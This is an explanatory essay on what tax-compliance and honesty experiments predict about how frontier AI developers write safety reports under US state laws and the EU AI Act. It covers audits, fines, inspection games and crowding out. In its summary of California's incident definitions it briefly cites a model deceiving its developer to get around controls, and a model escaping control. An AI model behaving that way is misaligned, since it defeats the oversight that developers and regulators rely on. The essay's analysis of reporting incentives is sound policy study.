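# What compliance experiments predict about AI developers facing safety audits

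## How compliance is studied, and what AI developers must report

In compliance experiments, economists change the conditions under which people or firms have to follow a rule and measure how far they follow it. Many of these experiments concern honest reporting. A taxpayer declares an income or a factory declares its emissions, and an authority that cannot see the true figure decides whether to check. Economists have run such experiments since the 1970s, in laboratories with students and in the field with real taxpayers and companies. The results are relevant to AI because several governments now require the companies that train the most capable AI models to report on those models' safety. These laws leave most of the testing to the companies, so the reports' value depends on how honestly the companies write them.

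Suppose a developer in California plans to release a new model in ten days. Its staff have tested whether the model can help a user make a biological weapon. The model scored above the company's own limit in one version of the test and below it in two others. The company could publish all three results and either postpone the release until it has added safeguards or call the bad result an outlier. It could also publish only the two good results, rerun the test with a different set-up and publish the new score, or raise the limit. The staff know which of these accounts would give a fair picture, but an outsider reading the report can't tell. The release is worth a great deal of money, and nobody at the company knows how likely it is that someone will ever compare the published report with the test records. A person filling in a tax return faces a similar decision, and economists have studied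 tax returns for far longer than safety reports.

### The tax evasion game

The usual laboratory tool is the tax evasion game. Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg ran the first one in 1978 with 15 Israeli psychology undergraduates, according to *40 Years of Tax Evasion Games* (Alm and Malézieux, 2020). The students received salary slips, reported an income for each month and paid tax on what they reported. The experimenters occasionally audited a random sample and fined those who had evaded. After each ten-month round, they totaled each student's net income (gross income less tax and fines). The instructions told students to accumulate as much net income as they could. The original game therefore tests calculation better than honesty, since a student who gave up income to report truthfully was ignoring the stated aim.

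Economists have since published well over 130 papers using versions of the game. The standard design runs like this, with invented numbers:

1. The participant receives an income of 100 units, either as a gift from the experimenter or as pay for a small task.
2. The participant chooses how much of it to report, anything from nothing to the full amount. Say the report is 60.
3. The participant pays tax on the reported income. At a tax rate of 30% this comes to 18 units instead of the 30 that an honest report would cost, and the participant keeps 82.
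4. A random draw decides whether the experimenter audits the report. In most versions the participant knows the odds, for example one in ten.
5. An audit uncovers all of the hidden income. The participant then pays a penalty on the 12 units of unpaid tax. If the penalty is twice the unpaid tax, it takes 24 units and leaves 58.
6. The game starts again with a new income, and at the end the experimenter usually converts the units into cash.

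An honest participant keeps 70 units whether or not they are audited. The evader in the example keeps 82 units if they escape an audit and 58 if they don't. According to deterrence theory, the choice between honesty and evasion depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it.

Experimenters change one element at a time to see how it affects what participants report. They raise the fine, the tax rate or the odds of an audit, or announce an amnesty. Some replace random audits with a history-based audit rule, under which past reports or violations affect the chance of the next audit. Others change the setting, for instance by replacing words such as "tax" and "audit" with neutral ones, or by spending the tax money on something that benefits the participants.

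Details of an experiment's design, such as the wording of its instructions, can have large effects in one study that later work does not confirm. Cadsby, Maynes and Trivedi found in 2006 that compliance was about 50% when the instructions invited participants to declare any amount, and almost 100% when the instructions directed them to declare their taxes. Alm and Malézieux pooled the individual data from 70 papers, with 256,801 observations on 16,467 participants, and found no effect from directing people in this way, from tax wording, or from making participants earn their income. Several earlier experiments had reported that tax wording raises compliance. In the pooled data, spending the collected taxes on the participants or on a real public good did raise compliance. The pooled results therefore deserve more weight than any one laboratory finding.

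Two features of the game are important for safety reports. First, participants usually know the odds of an audit, whereas real taxpayers seldom do, because tax authorities rarely publish them. The few laboratory experiments that hide the odds have settled little, according to Alm and Malézieux. Second, an audit in the game never misses anything, so the chance of being audited is also the chance of being caught. Outside the laboratory, the two can differ. The audit probability is the chance that someone checks a given report. The detection probability is the chance that someone finds out a false or misleading report, and it equals the audit probability multiplied by the chance that a check finds the fault. If an authority checks half of all reports and its checks find one fault in five, the detection probability is 10%.

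Economists also measure compliance on two margins. The extensive margin is whether someone complies fully, and the intensive margin is how much people who don't comply fully still report. If ten participants have 100 units each, and five report everything while the other five report 40, the group reports 70% of its income. Suppose stricter enforcement then makes two of the evaders honest, but the other three decide that if they are going to take the risk they may as well hide more, and cut their reports to 10. The group now reports 73%, so the average has hardly changed even though more participants are honest and the remaining evaders hide far more.

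In the pooled data, higher audit probabilities and heavier fines each make people less likely to evade, and each has a larger effect when the other is high. Among people who do evade, however, a heavier fine reduces the amount they report, and the reduction is larger when an audit is more likely.

The extensive margin is whether the developer with three test results publishes a full and fair account of all three. The intensive margin is how much of the bad news an incomplete report still contains. Such a report might give the score without the explanation, or only a sentence about "mixed results". A rule could increase the number of complete safety reports while making the incomplete ones less informative, and a count of complete reports would not show the second effect.

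### Experiments in the field

Experimenters in a laboratory hand out the income, so they know exactly how much each participant hides. Alm and Malézieux point out that this information is very hard to get outside the laboratory. The main weakness of laboratory experiments is external validity, or how far a result holds for other people, stakes and settings. For example, a student who risks a few euros may not behave like a company that risks a product launch.

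Field experiments have real stakes, but researchers have less control over them. Researchers work with an authority that treats a random selection of taxpayers or firms differently. In a typical letter experiment, a tax authority writes to randomly chosen taxpayers, either warning them that it will look closely at their returns or reminding them that most people pay what they owe. The researchers then compare these taxpayers' returns with those of taxpayers who received no letter. Because the letters were assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the letter.

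Other field experiments study firms. A regulator may visit a random half of its industrial plants more often, or plants may be randomly assigned auditors who work under new rules. In the second design, researchers often add a back-check, in which a second, independent team measures the same chimney or drain to see whether the auditor reported truthfully.

Without a back-check or a thorough audit, a field experiment can measure changes in what people report, but not how accurate the reports are. If reported income rises by 5% after a warning letter, evasion has probably fallen, but the researchers don't know how much remains. A letter also changes what recipients believe about audits, which is different from changing the audits themselves. Real taxpayers already face some enforcement, so a field experiment measures the effect of adding a little more. Only laboratory experiments can easily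 test how people behave when there is no chance of an audit.

### What AI developers report

The American state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The first of these laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious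 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits such risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and its use of outside evaluators. The developer sets the thresholds itself and must review the framework every year.

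With each new model, the developer publishes a system card that includes the results of its safety tests. The statute requires a "transparency report" no later than the model's release, and a system card meets this requirement. A large developer's card must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Incident reports go to the government and stay confidential. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury after model theft, tampering or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed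 to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The unfavourable weapons test in the example does not meet the definition of an incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived anyone. The public should therefore learn of it from the system card. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that left out the bad result would presumably argue that it had judged that version of the test unsound. Releasing the model in breach of its own framework would be a separate violation. However, the developer could change the limit first, and as the statute is worded, it would have 30 days to publish the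 new framework and a justification. With the release ten days away, the public might learn of the changed limit almost three weeks after the model came out.

A developer can also avoid learning something it would rather not report, because it decides which tests to run and how thorough to make them. Participants in a tax evasion game always know their true income, so they don't have this option.

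According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), the California law is meant to have companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. So far, the law provides for only limited verification. It directs California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but does not assign any office to review system cards. It does protect employees who work on critical safety risks and tell the authorities about a violation or a serious danger. These employees are often the only people who could recognise a misleading card. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models.

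### The rules as of December 2026

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of the definitions in California's earlier law. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* gives the signing dates for New York, and the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the dates on which the three state laws take effect. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes comparable duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out the powers to enforce those duties, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the maximum fine is at least €15 million and that older models have a transition period.

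| Law | Main duties | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; system card or equivalent; incident reports within 15 days | No duty | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; system card or equivalent; incident reports within 72 hours | No duty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports | Signed 19 December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 |
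| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework; system card or equivalent; incident reports within 72 hours | Every year, by an independent third party | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Notice to the Commission of the most advanced models; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents | No yearly audit; the AI Office can request access to a model for evaluations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025, for older models from 2 August 2027; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

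The state penalties in the table apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish a required document, make a misleading statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. Illinois also penalizes those that skip their audit. New York and Illinois can add $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration statement. The American maximum fines are fixed sums, while the European maximum grows with the company, which affects whether the fines are large enough to deter.

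Illinois is the only one of the four jurisdictions where every large developer will face an outside audit every year. The auditor, who cannot have a financial stake in the developer, must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the part of the law that covers the framework, the system card and the ban on misleading statements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls and explain any material deviation. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. In the tax evasion game's terms, 2028 is when the audit probability for a large developer will rise to 1. The detection probability is harder to guess, because the auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the statute does not require anyone to repeat the developer's tests.

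The European Commission's AI Office can go further than any American state. Besides imposing fines, it can require a provider to reduce a risk and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office says on its enforcement page that its first tool of choice is talks with the company, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and that it reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Wilson Sonsini considers it hard to predict how the Office will use those powers. A developer that misjudges a test result may therefore expect talks before a fine, although giving the Office inaccurate information can itself lead to a fine.

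California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1405, signed the same day, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

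The "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft that DLA Piper described in July 2026, would have the federal government license private auditors and require large developers to hire them. In late September, however, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

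California's law has been in force for eleven months, New York's and Illinois's have yet to take effect, and the first compulsory audits are more than a year away. The experimental evidence comes from students in laboratories, taxpayers who received letters and industrial plants that inspectors visited, so every prediction about frontier developers is an extrapolation. A direct test would also be difficult because few companies pass both the computing and the revenue thresholds. If a regulator randomly chose five of ten such companies to audit, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from the ordinary differences between them. Developers also read one another's system cards, so an audit of one company could change what its rivals publish. The unaudited companies would then no longer show how developers report in the absence of audits.

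## The case for deterrence: audits and fines make reports more honest

The modern version of deterrence theory, which treats a dishonest report as a gamble, comes from the economist Gary Becker. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. An authority can therefore change their behaviour by changing what they stand to lose, without improving their character.

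Becker's main question was how much enforcement a society should pay for. Police, courts and inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. If offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, they respond to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. An authority could then halve the chance of catching an offender, double the fine, and deter just as many people for less money. The cheapest policy would therefore be very rare checks and enormous fines. Becker saw that this reasoning fails if offenders enjoy taking risks, and noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

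### Why evasion usually pays

In 1972 Allingham and Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax, and most tax evasion games follow their model. Alm and Malézieux set out a simple version, which puts the game into symbols. Income is I, the reported amount R, the tax rate t and the audit probability p, and an audited evader pays f times the unpaid tax. The charge includes the unpaid tax itself, so f = 2 means repaying the tax plus a fine of the same size. The unpaid tax is t(I − R), and the taxpayer ends up with one of two amounts:

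- without an audit, I − tR;
- with an audit, I − tR − f × t(I − R).

On average, an evader keeps I − tR − pf × t(I − R), while an honest taxpayer keeps I − tI. The difference is t(I − R) × (1 − pf), so the evader gains an average of 1 − pf for each unit of tax left unpaid. Evasion is therefore profitable on average whenever pf is below 1. Since every unit brings the same gain, a risk-neutral taxpayer who evades at all should hide all their income.

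Suppose the authority audits 5% of returns and charges twice the unpaid tax. Then pf is 0.1, and a taxpayer who leaves €100 of tax unpaid gains €90 on average. In 95 cases out of 100 they keep the €100, and in the other five they pay €200 and are €100 worse off than if they had been honest. To make honesty the better choice, the authority would have to audit more than half of all returns or charge more than 20 times the unpaid tax.

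Allingham and Sandmo assumed that taxpayers dislike risk, which makes the model less extreme. For example, a taxpayer might have an income of 100 units, a tax rate of 30%, and satisfaction that rises with the logarithm of what they keep, a common assumption in economics. If the authority audits 20% of returns and charges three times the unpaid tax, this person does best by reporting about 53 units. If it audits 5% and charges twice the unpaid tax, they still do best by reporting nothing.

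However, dislike of risk cannot explain complete honesty when pf is below 1. Hiding a very small amount carries very little risk and still brings a positive average gain, so even someone who dislikes risk would hide a little. A later review of the theory, *An Evasive Topic*, therefore considers other assumptions about taxpayers' preferences that could explain why some never evade.

Participants in laboratory experiments report much more of their income than the risk-neutral model predicts. Across the experiments that Alm and Malézieux pooled, the audit probability averaged 20% and the fine was about twice the unpaid tax, on top of repayment. That makes f about 3 and pf about 0.6, so evading should have paid in a typical experiment. Participants still reported 65% of their income on average. They reported all of it in 45% of their decisions and none of it in 19%, and few of them reported about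 half. This is only a rough test, because the averages cover very different experiments.

Risk aversion is an unlikely explanation. The average income at stake in a decision was less than €4, and people who turned down good gambles over such small sums would have to be implausibly cautious about large ones. Participants' scores on tests of risk attitude also had almost no relation to how much income they reported. The simplest form of deterrence theory therefore predicts too much dishonesty, at least when stakes are small. It could still correctly predict how reporting changes when the authority changes the odds of an audit or the size of the fine.

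### Changing the odds and the fine

Alm and Malézieux pooled data from 70 of the 137 papers they tried to include; most of the other datasets no longer existed. The participants came from 19 countries, and 91% were students. Just 3% of participants always hid everything, and 13% were always honest. The other 83% varied their behaviour, so most had some room to respond to enforcement.

Deterrence theory does well at predicting whether people misreport at all (the extensive margin). The theory multiplies the probability of an audit by the size of the fine, since a fine has no force if nobody audits. Frequent audits and heavy fines should therefore strengthen each other's effect, and they did in the pooled data.

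Alm and Malézieux conclude that audits deter much more than fines do, although in theory the two are interchangeable. But their estimates are in different units. The audit estimate is for going from no chance of an audit to a certainty of one, while the fine estimate is for an increase equal to the unpaid tax. Converted to comparable terms, the estimates imply that doubling the average fine raises full compliance about three-quarters as much as doubling the average audit probability. The theory would predict about two-thirds, since doubling the fine doesn't change the unpaid tax that must be repaid. So for full compliance, the pooled data give little reason to think that fines are weak in themselves.

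The theory predicts poorly how much income evaders report (the intensive margin). With an average fine, raising the audit probability by 10 percentage points lowered the share of income that evaders reported by about 3.4 points. Increasing the fine by the amount of the unpaid tax lowered that share by about 4 points when the audit probability was 30%, but raised it by about 2 points when the probability was 10%.

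Alm and Malézieux suggest that groups of evaders may develop a norm of non-compliance, but there could be a simpler explanation. These estimates cover only people who hid something. If stricter enforcement turns the people who hid a little into honest reporters, those who hide a lot make up more of the remaining evaders, and average compliance among evaders falls even if nobody hides more than before. It is therefore safer to say that the evaders who remain under strict enforcement were already less honest than to say that enforcement made them so. The finding that audits and fines work against each other among evaders also comes mainly from the American and Italian data, which make up about 40% of the observations.

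The tax rate also matters, because it determines how much an honest report costs. In the pooled data, higher tax rates made full compliance less likely. A standard version of the theory predicts the opposite when fines are proportional to the unpaid tax, because higher taxes leave people poorer and therefore more cautious.

### Warning letters

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) pooled experiments with letters to taxpayers in around 40 countries and sorted the letters by content. A plain reminder gives the deadline and explains how to pay. A deterrence letter mentions audits or penalties. One such letter told taxpayers in Argentina that a debt of 1,000 pesos would cost them another 268 pesos by the end of the year and could lead to legal action. Most of the remaining letters appealed to morality in a broad sense, by describing the public services that taxes fund, stating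 that most people pay on time, or calling payment a duty to the community.

| Letter | Effect on the share of taxpayers who comply | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | – | 25% |
| Reminder | 2.7 percentage points | 27.7% |
| Reminder with a moral or other non-threatening message | a further 1.4 points | 29.1% |
| Reminder with a deterrence message | a further 3.2 points | 30.9% |

Threats thus added more than twice as much as the other messages. Within individual experiments, deterrence letters also beat the non-threatening ones, by 2.4 percentage points on average. Explicit moral appeals did 2.8 points worse than deterrence letters, and the other two kinds of moral message did about as badly. Antinyan and Asatryan suggest that money may matter more to taxpayers than morality, or that a tax authority's letter may be better at changing people's beliefs about audits than their beliefs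 about right and wrong.

The main limitation of this evidence for safety reports is that most of it doesn't measure honest reporting. About 60% of the estimates concern whether taxpayers paid, and another 20% whether they filed a return. More than half concern people who had already missed a deadline. An authority usually knows that a late payer owes money, but a misleading report hides the facts the authority would need. The letters therefore show that threats get people to do something visible, which is easier than getting them to reveal something hidden. The effects were also somewhat weaker when measured more than two months after the letter, and selective publication has probably inflated them.

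*Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) describes a Minnesota experiment that came closer to measuring what people reveal. In 1995, the state sent 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers a letter saying it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Compared with taxpayers who received no letter, recipients with low and middle incomes increased the tax they reported from the year before, especially if they had income that was easy to hide. But high-income recipients reported less than high-income taxpayers who received no letter.

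The basic model can't explain this result, since the letter raised the perceived chance of an audit and should have made everyone more careful. Wealthy taxpayers with professional advisers may expect an audit to end in a negotiation, so they report a low figure first to leave room for concessions. The warning might also prompt others to hire an adviser, who finds legal ways to report less. Either explanation would make the result relevant to frontier developers, which resemble these taxpayers in having lawyers and reporting on matters where experts can disagree.

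### When the inspector also chooses

In the tax evasion game, people are audited at random. Outside the laboratory, a person or an office decides whom to audit, and checking takes time and money. Game theorists model this as the inspection game, in which one player chooses whether to break a rule and another chooses whether to inspect.

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) and *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) tested that conclusion with 196 participants. Some could steal from one another, while others acted as inspectors. A theft brought the thief 5 points. An inspector spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The fine for a thief was 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. The table shows the payoffs to each side, excluding what a participant might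 lose to another thief.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Participant steals | Participant: −1 with the low fine, −20 with the high fine; inspector: +5 | Participant: +5; inspector: 0 |
| Participant does not steal | Participant: 0; inspector: −5 | Participant: 0; inspector: 0 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If participants always stole, inspectors would always inspect, making stealing unprofitable. If participants then stopped stealing, inspectors would stop inspecting, and stealing would become profitable again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

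The two rates follow from the payoffs. If a share s of participants steal, an inspection earns the inspector 10 × s − 5 points on average, which is zero when s is 50%. Inspectors would always inspect if more people stole and never inspect if fewer did. If inspectors check a share c of cases and the fine is F, a theft earns the thief 5 − c × F points on average. This is zero when c = 5/F, which is 83% with the low fine and 20% with the high one.

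In general, the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a violation, and the inspection rate equals the gain from a violation divided by the fine. The formula for violations does not include the fine. If the fine rises from 6 to 25 points while inspectors still check 83% of cases, stealing becomes a bad bet and people stop. Inspectors then lose 5 points on every check, so they cut back. Once they check fewer than 20% of cases, stealing pays again. Thefts return to 50%, and the only lasting effect of the larger fine is that inspectors check less often.

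Participants first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, the computer randomly matched two potential thieves with two inspectors, and everyone learned afterwards what the people they were matched with had done. Some sessions began with the low fine and others with the high one, so practice alone could not explain a difference in behavior between the two fines.

The larger fine reduced inspections, but by less than the fall from 83% to 20% that the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, it also reduced theft, and this effect was stronger. With the high fine, inspectors checked more often than they should have and participants stole less than half the time. With the low fine, inspectors checked too rarely and participants stole more than half the time. Rauhut found that people learn slowly in this game. Rauhut and Junker conclude that fines deter because people do not reason as strategically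 as the theory assumes.

That conclusion is only partly reassuring, because students who play 30 rounds have little time to learn how inspectors react, whereas a company's lawyers can study an enforcement office for years. Enforcers also learn, and a legislature that sees few violations may cut their budget. The experiment supports fines as a deterrent, but it also confirms that heavier fines tempt inspectors to do less.

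In the formulas, the equilibrium violation rate also falls if inspections become cheaper or inspectors gain more from finding a fault, even if the fine stays the same. Halving the inspection cost in the experiment, from 5 points to 2.5, would lower the predicted theft rate from 50% to 25%. Requiring AI developers to keep test records in order and open them to an inspector might reduce violations by making inspections cheaper.

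### Audit odds that nobody knows

An inspector can also avoid the mixed equilibrium by making a binding promise. If the high-fine inspectors commit to checking 21% of cases, a theft loses a quarter of a point on average, so a rational participant never steals. That inspection rate is barely above the equilibrium rate of 20%, yet the predicted theft rate falls from 50% to zero. The promise has to be binding because once everyone is honest, each inspection wastes the inspector's money. A statute that fixes the number of audits could make it binding.

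Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, reach a similar result for AI companies. In their model, users ask a company to remove their personal data from a trained model. Thorough removal makes the trained model perform worse, so the company is tempted to remove the data incompletely, and an auditor who tests for this may not notice. They prove that the auditor gets better value for its money by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret. In their simulations with real data, the company usually benefits too. The result is theoretical and depends on companies believing the announcement.

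The few laboratory experiments that hid the odds of an audit do not settle whether secrecy makes people report more honestly, and Alm and Malézieux find the theory no clearer. A common argument for secrecy is that people who do not know the odds will imagine the worst. The warning letters are indirect evidence that beliefs about the odds matter, since some taxpayers complied after reading them although enforcement had usually not changed.

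In several laboratory experiments, participants reported less income immediately after an audit, even though the odds of another one had not changed. Alm and Malézieux list several possible reasons, including a mistaken belief that a second audit is unlikely so soon, a wish to win back the lost money, and a weaker personal motive to pay. Most field studies of taxpayers find little or no such effect, although one study of companies found a similar one. In another experiment, compliance improved when participants had to wait to learn whether they had been audited, possibly because the delay made audits seem more likely.

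Frontier developers have even less evidence than taxpayers about how likely they are to be audited. Millions of people file tax returns every year, and advisers get a sense of which ones attract an audit. Only a few companies publish system cards under the new laws, and enforcement has barely begun, so their estimates will depend heavily on the first few cases. A well-publicized investigation could make all of them more careful, and several years without one could convince them that nobody is checking.

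### What deterrence predicts for developers

A developer gains from a misleading system card by avoiding the losses an honest one would have caused, such as a delayed launch or a lost customer. The expected cost of the misleading card is the probability of detection times the sum of the penalty and any other losses from exposure. A fine smaller than the gain therefore cannot deter by itself, however likely detection is. Dishonesty should also be concentrated where honest reporting would hurt the company. Deterrence theory gives no reason to doubt most results in a system card, because they are harmless to the company. The doubtful ones are results that could delay a valuable release, such as a failed weapons test ten days before a planned launch.

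California's law sets penalties but assigns no one to check system cards. According to the theory, it should have little effect on what developers say about unfavourable tests, unless they fear an employee will report them. New York's larger fines, which start in January 2027, should add little for the same reason.

The largest change should come in 2028, when yearly audits begin in Illinois. The statute commits enforcers to these audits, so they cannot respond to good behaviour by auditing fewer companies. A developer with three test results, one of them bad, would have to expect the auditor to see all three. Deterrence theory predicts that the developer would publish all three if the auditor reads the test records and the consequences of hiding a result are worse for the developer than a delay.

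The law sets the number of audits but not the effort put into each one. An auditor who has found nothing for several years has the same reason to relax as an inspector in the laboratory. If a heavier fine made faults rarer, the auditor would have even more reason to. If the inspection game is a good guide, later audits will be less thorough than the first ones, unless auditors gain something from finding a fault.

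If the pooled laboratory data are a good guide, audits would also make more system cards complete, but the incomplete ones would become less informative. The Minnesota result suggests a different risk in the European Union, where the AI Office prefers to begin with talks. A developer that expects to negotiate may leave unfavourable results out of its first report and wait for the Office to ask for them.

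## The case for norms: many people report honestly when nobody checks

Participants in tax evasion games are more honest than simple deterrence theory predicts, but fear of being caught could still explain part of their honesty, since the experimenters audit some of them. To remove that fear, economists designed experiments in which nobody could catch an individual liar. Many participants still tell the truth, and give up money to do so. This is the main evidence that honesty also rests on norms, the rules of right conduct that people apply to themselves and to one another.

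### Lies that nobody can detect

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, had 389 students in Zurich roll a die in private and report the number. Reporting a 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters also told the students to roll again afterwards to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing would not reveal the first roll. Anyone could claim a 5 and collect five francs, whatever they had rolled.

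Nobody can tell whether a particular student lied, but the group's reports show roughly how much the students lied overall. A fair die lands on each number one time in six, so an honest group would claim each payment about 16.7% of the time.

| Payment claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Few people would lie to earn nothing, so the 6.4% who claimed a zero payment were probably honest. Honest students must have rolled each of the other five numbers about as often, which puts their total share at six times 6.4%, or about 39%. A student who cared only about money would always claim five francs. Claims of five francs exceeded the rate expected from honest reports by 18.3 percentage points. Some students who cared only about money would really have rolled a 5, and including them puts this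 type at no more than 22% of the group.

The excess of four-franc claims comes from partial liars, who claimed more than their roll earned but less than the maximum. Modesty explains little of this restraint, since 85% of 34 other students took the full five francs when they could simply choose a payment without rolling a die.

Tripling the payments made no clear difference, and neither did a procedure that hid each student's claim from the experimenters. But among 111 students who happened to take part twice, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second, and the estimated share of honest students fell to 27%. This would be a bad sign for safety reports, because developers write a new system card for each model.

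Later evidence is more encouraging. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 experiments of this type, with more than 44,000 participants. Suppose people toss a coin in private and receive a dollar for reporting heads and nothing for reporting tails. An honest group would earn 50 cents per person on average, and a group that always reported heads would earn a dollar. The actual participants earned the equivalent of 62 cents, so they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. People who made repeated reports claimed less than others, and raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 had almost no effect on what people reported.

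### Being honest and looking honest

Next, Abeler and colleagues asked why people hold back. They turned a wide range of explanations into mathematical models and ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to rule them out. Two models survived, and both combine a dislike of lying with a wish to look honest. In a simple version, the value of a false report to the person making it is

r − c − g × L(r)

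where r is the payment for the report, c is the fixed cost of telling a lie, L(r) is the share of liars among all the people who make the same report, and g measures how much the person minds being taken for a liar. A truthful report avoids the cost c but may still look suspicious.

Suppose a student rolls a 1. Of the students who claim five francs, 60% are lying. Of those who claim four, 20% are lying, and nobody lies to earn one franc. If c is 1 and g is 3, claiming five francs is worth 5 − 1 − 1.8 = 2.2, claiming four is worth 4 − 1 − 0.6 = 2.4, and telling the truth is worth 1, so the student tells a partial lie by claiming four. If c is 3 instead, claiming four is worth only 0.4, and the student tells the truth.

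The new experiments gave reasons for including both a dislike of lying and a wish to look honest in the model. In one, participants privately drew one of two outcomes, and the better-paid outcome had either a 10% or a 60% chance of coming up. Moving from 10% to 60% raised the share of people who lied about a bad draw by almost 30 percentage points. A dislike of lying alone cannot explain this, because the lie is the same in both cases, but a claim to have won looks more suspicious when winning is rare. Participants also lied less when a computer made the draw and the experimenters could later see the true result, although a lie still carried no penalty. But a wish to look honest is not enough by itself, because the model predicts that people who cared only about appearances would often all make the same report, which never happened.

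Researchers shifted participants' estimates of the share of others who would claim the better outcome by more than 20 percentage points, but the participants' own claims barely changed. This is evidence against the popular explanation that people lie because they think everyone else does.

The model implies that if most system cards report that an AI system stayed below the developer's limit, another such report raises little suspicion even when it is false. It also gives another reason to make developers keep test records that an outsider could inspect. Staff would know that a false statement could one day be traced to them, which should make reports more honest even if nobody is ever fined.

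### When a fine makes things worse

If people have their own motive to comply, a fine might weaken it. Economists call this crowding out, and their best-known example is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000). They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived ten or more minutes late, and they dropped it at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four centres never had a fine.

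| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres removed it. A common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about making a teacher wait, and that the fine turned the teacher's time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so they may have feared a serious one, such as losing their place. The fine suggested that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

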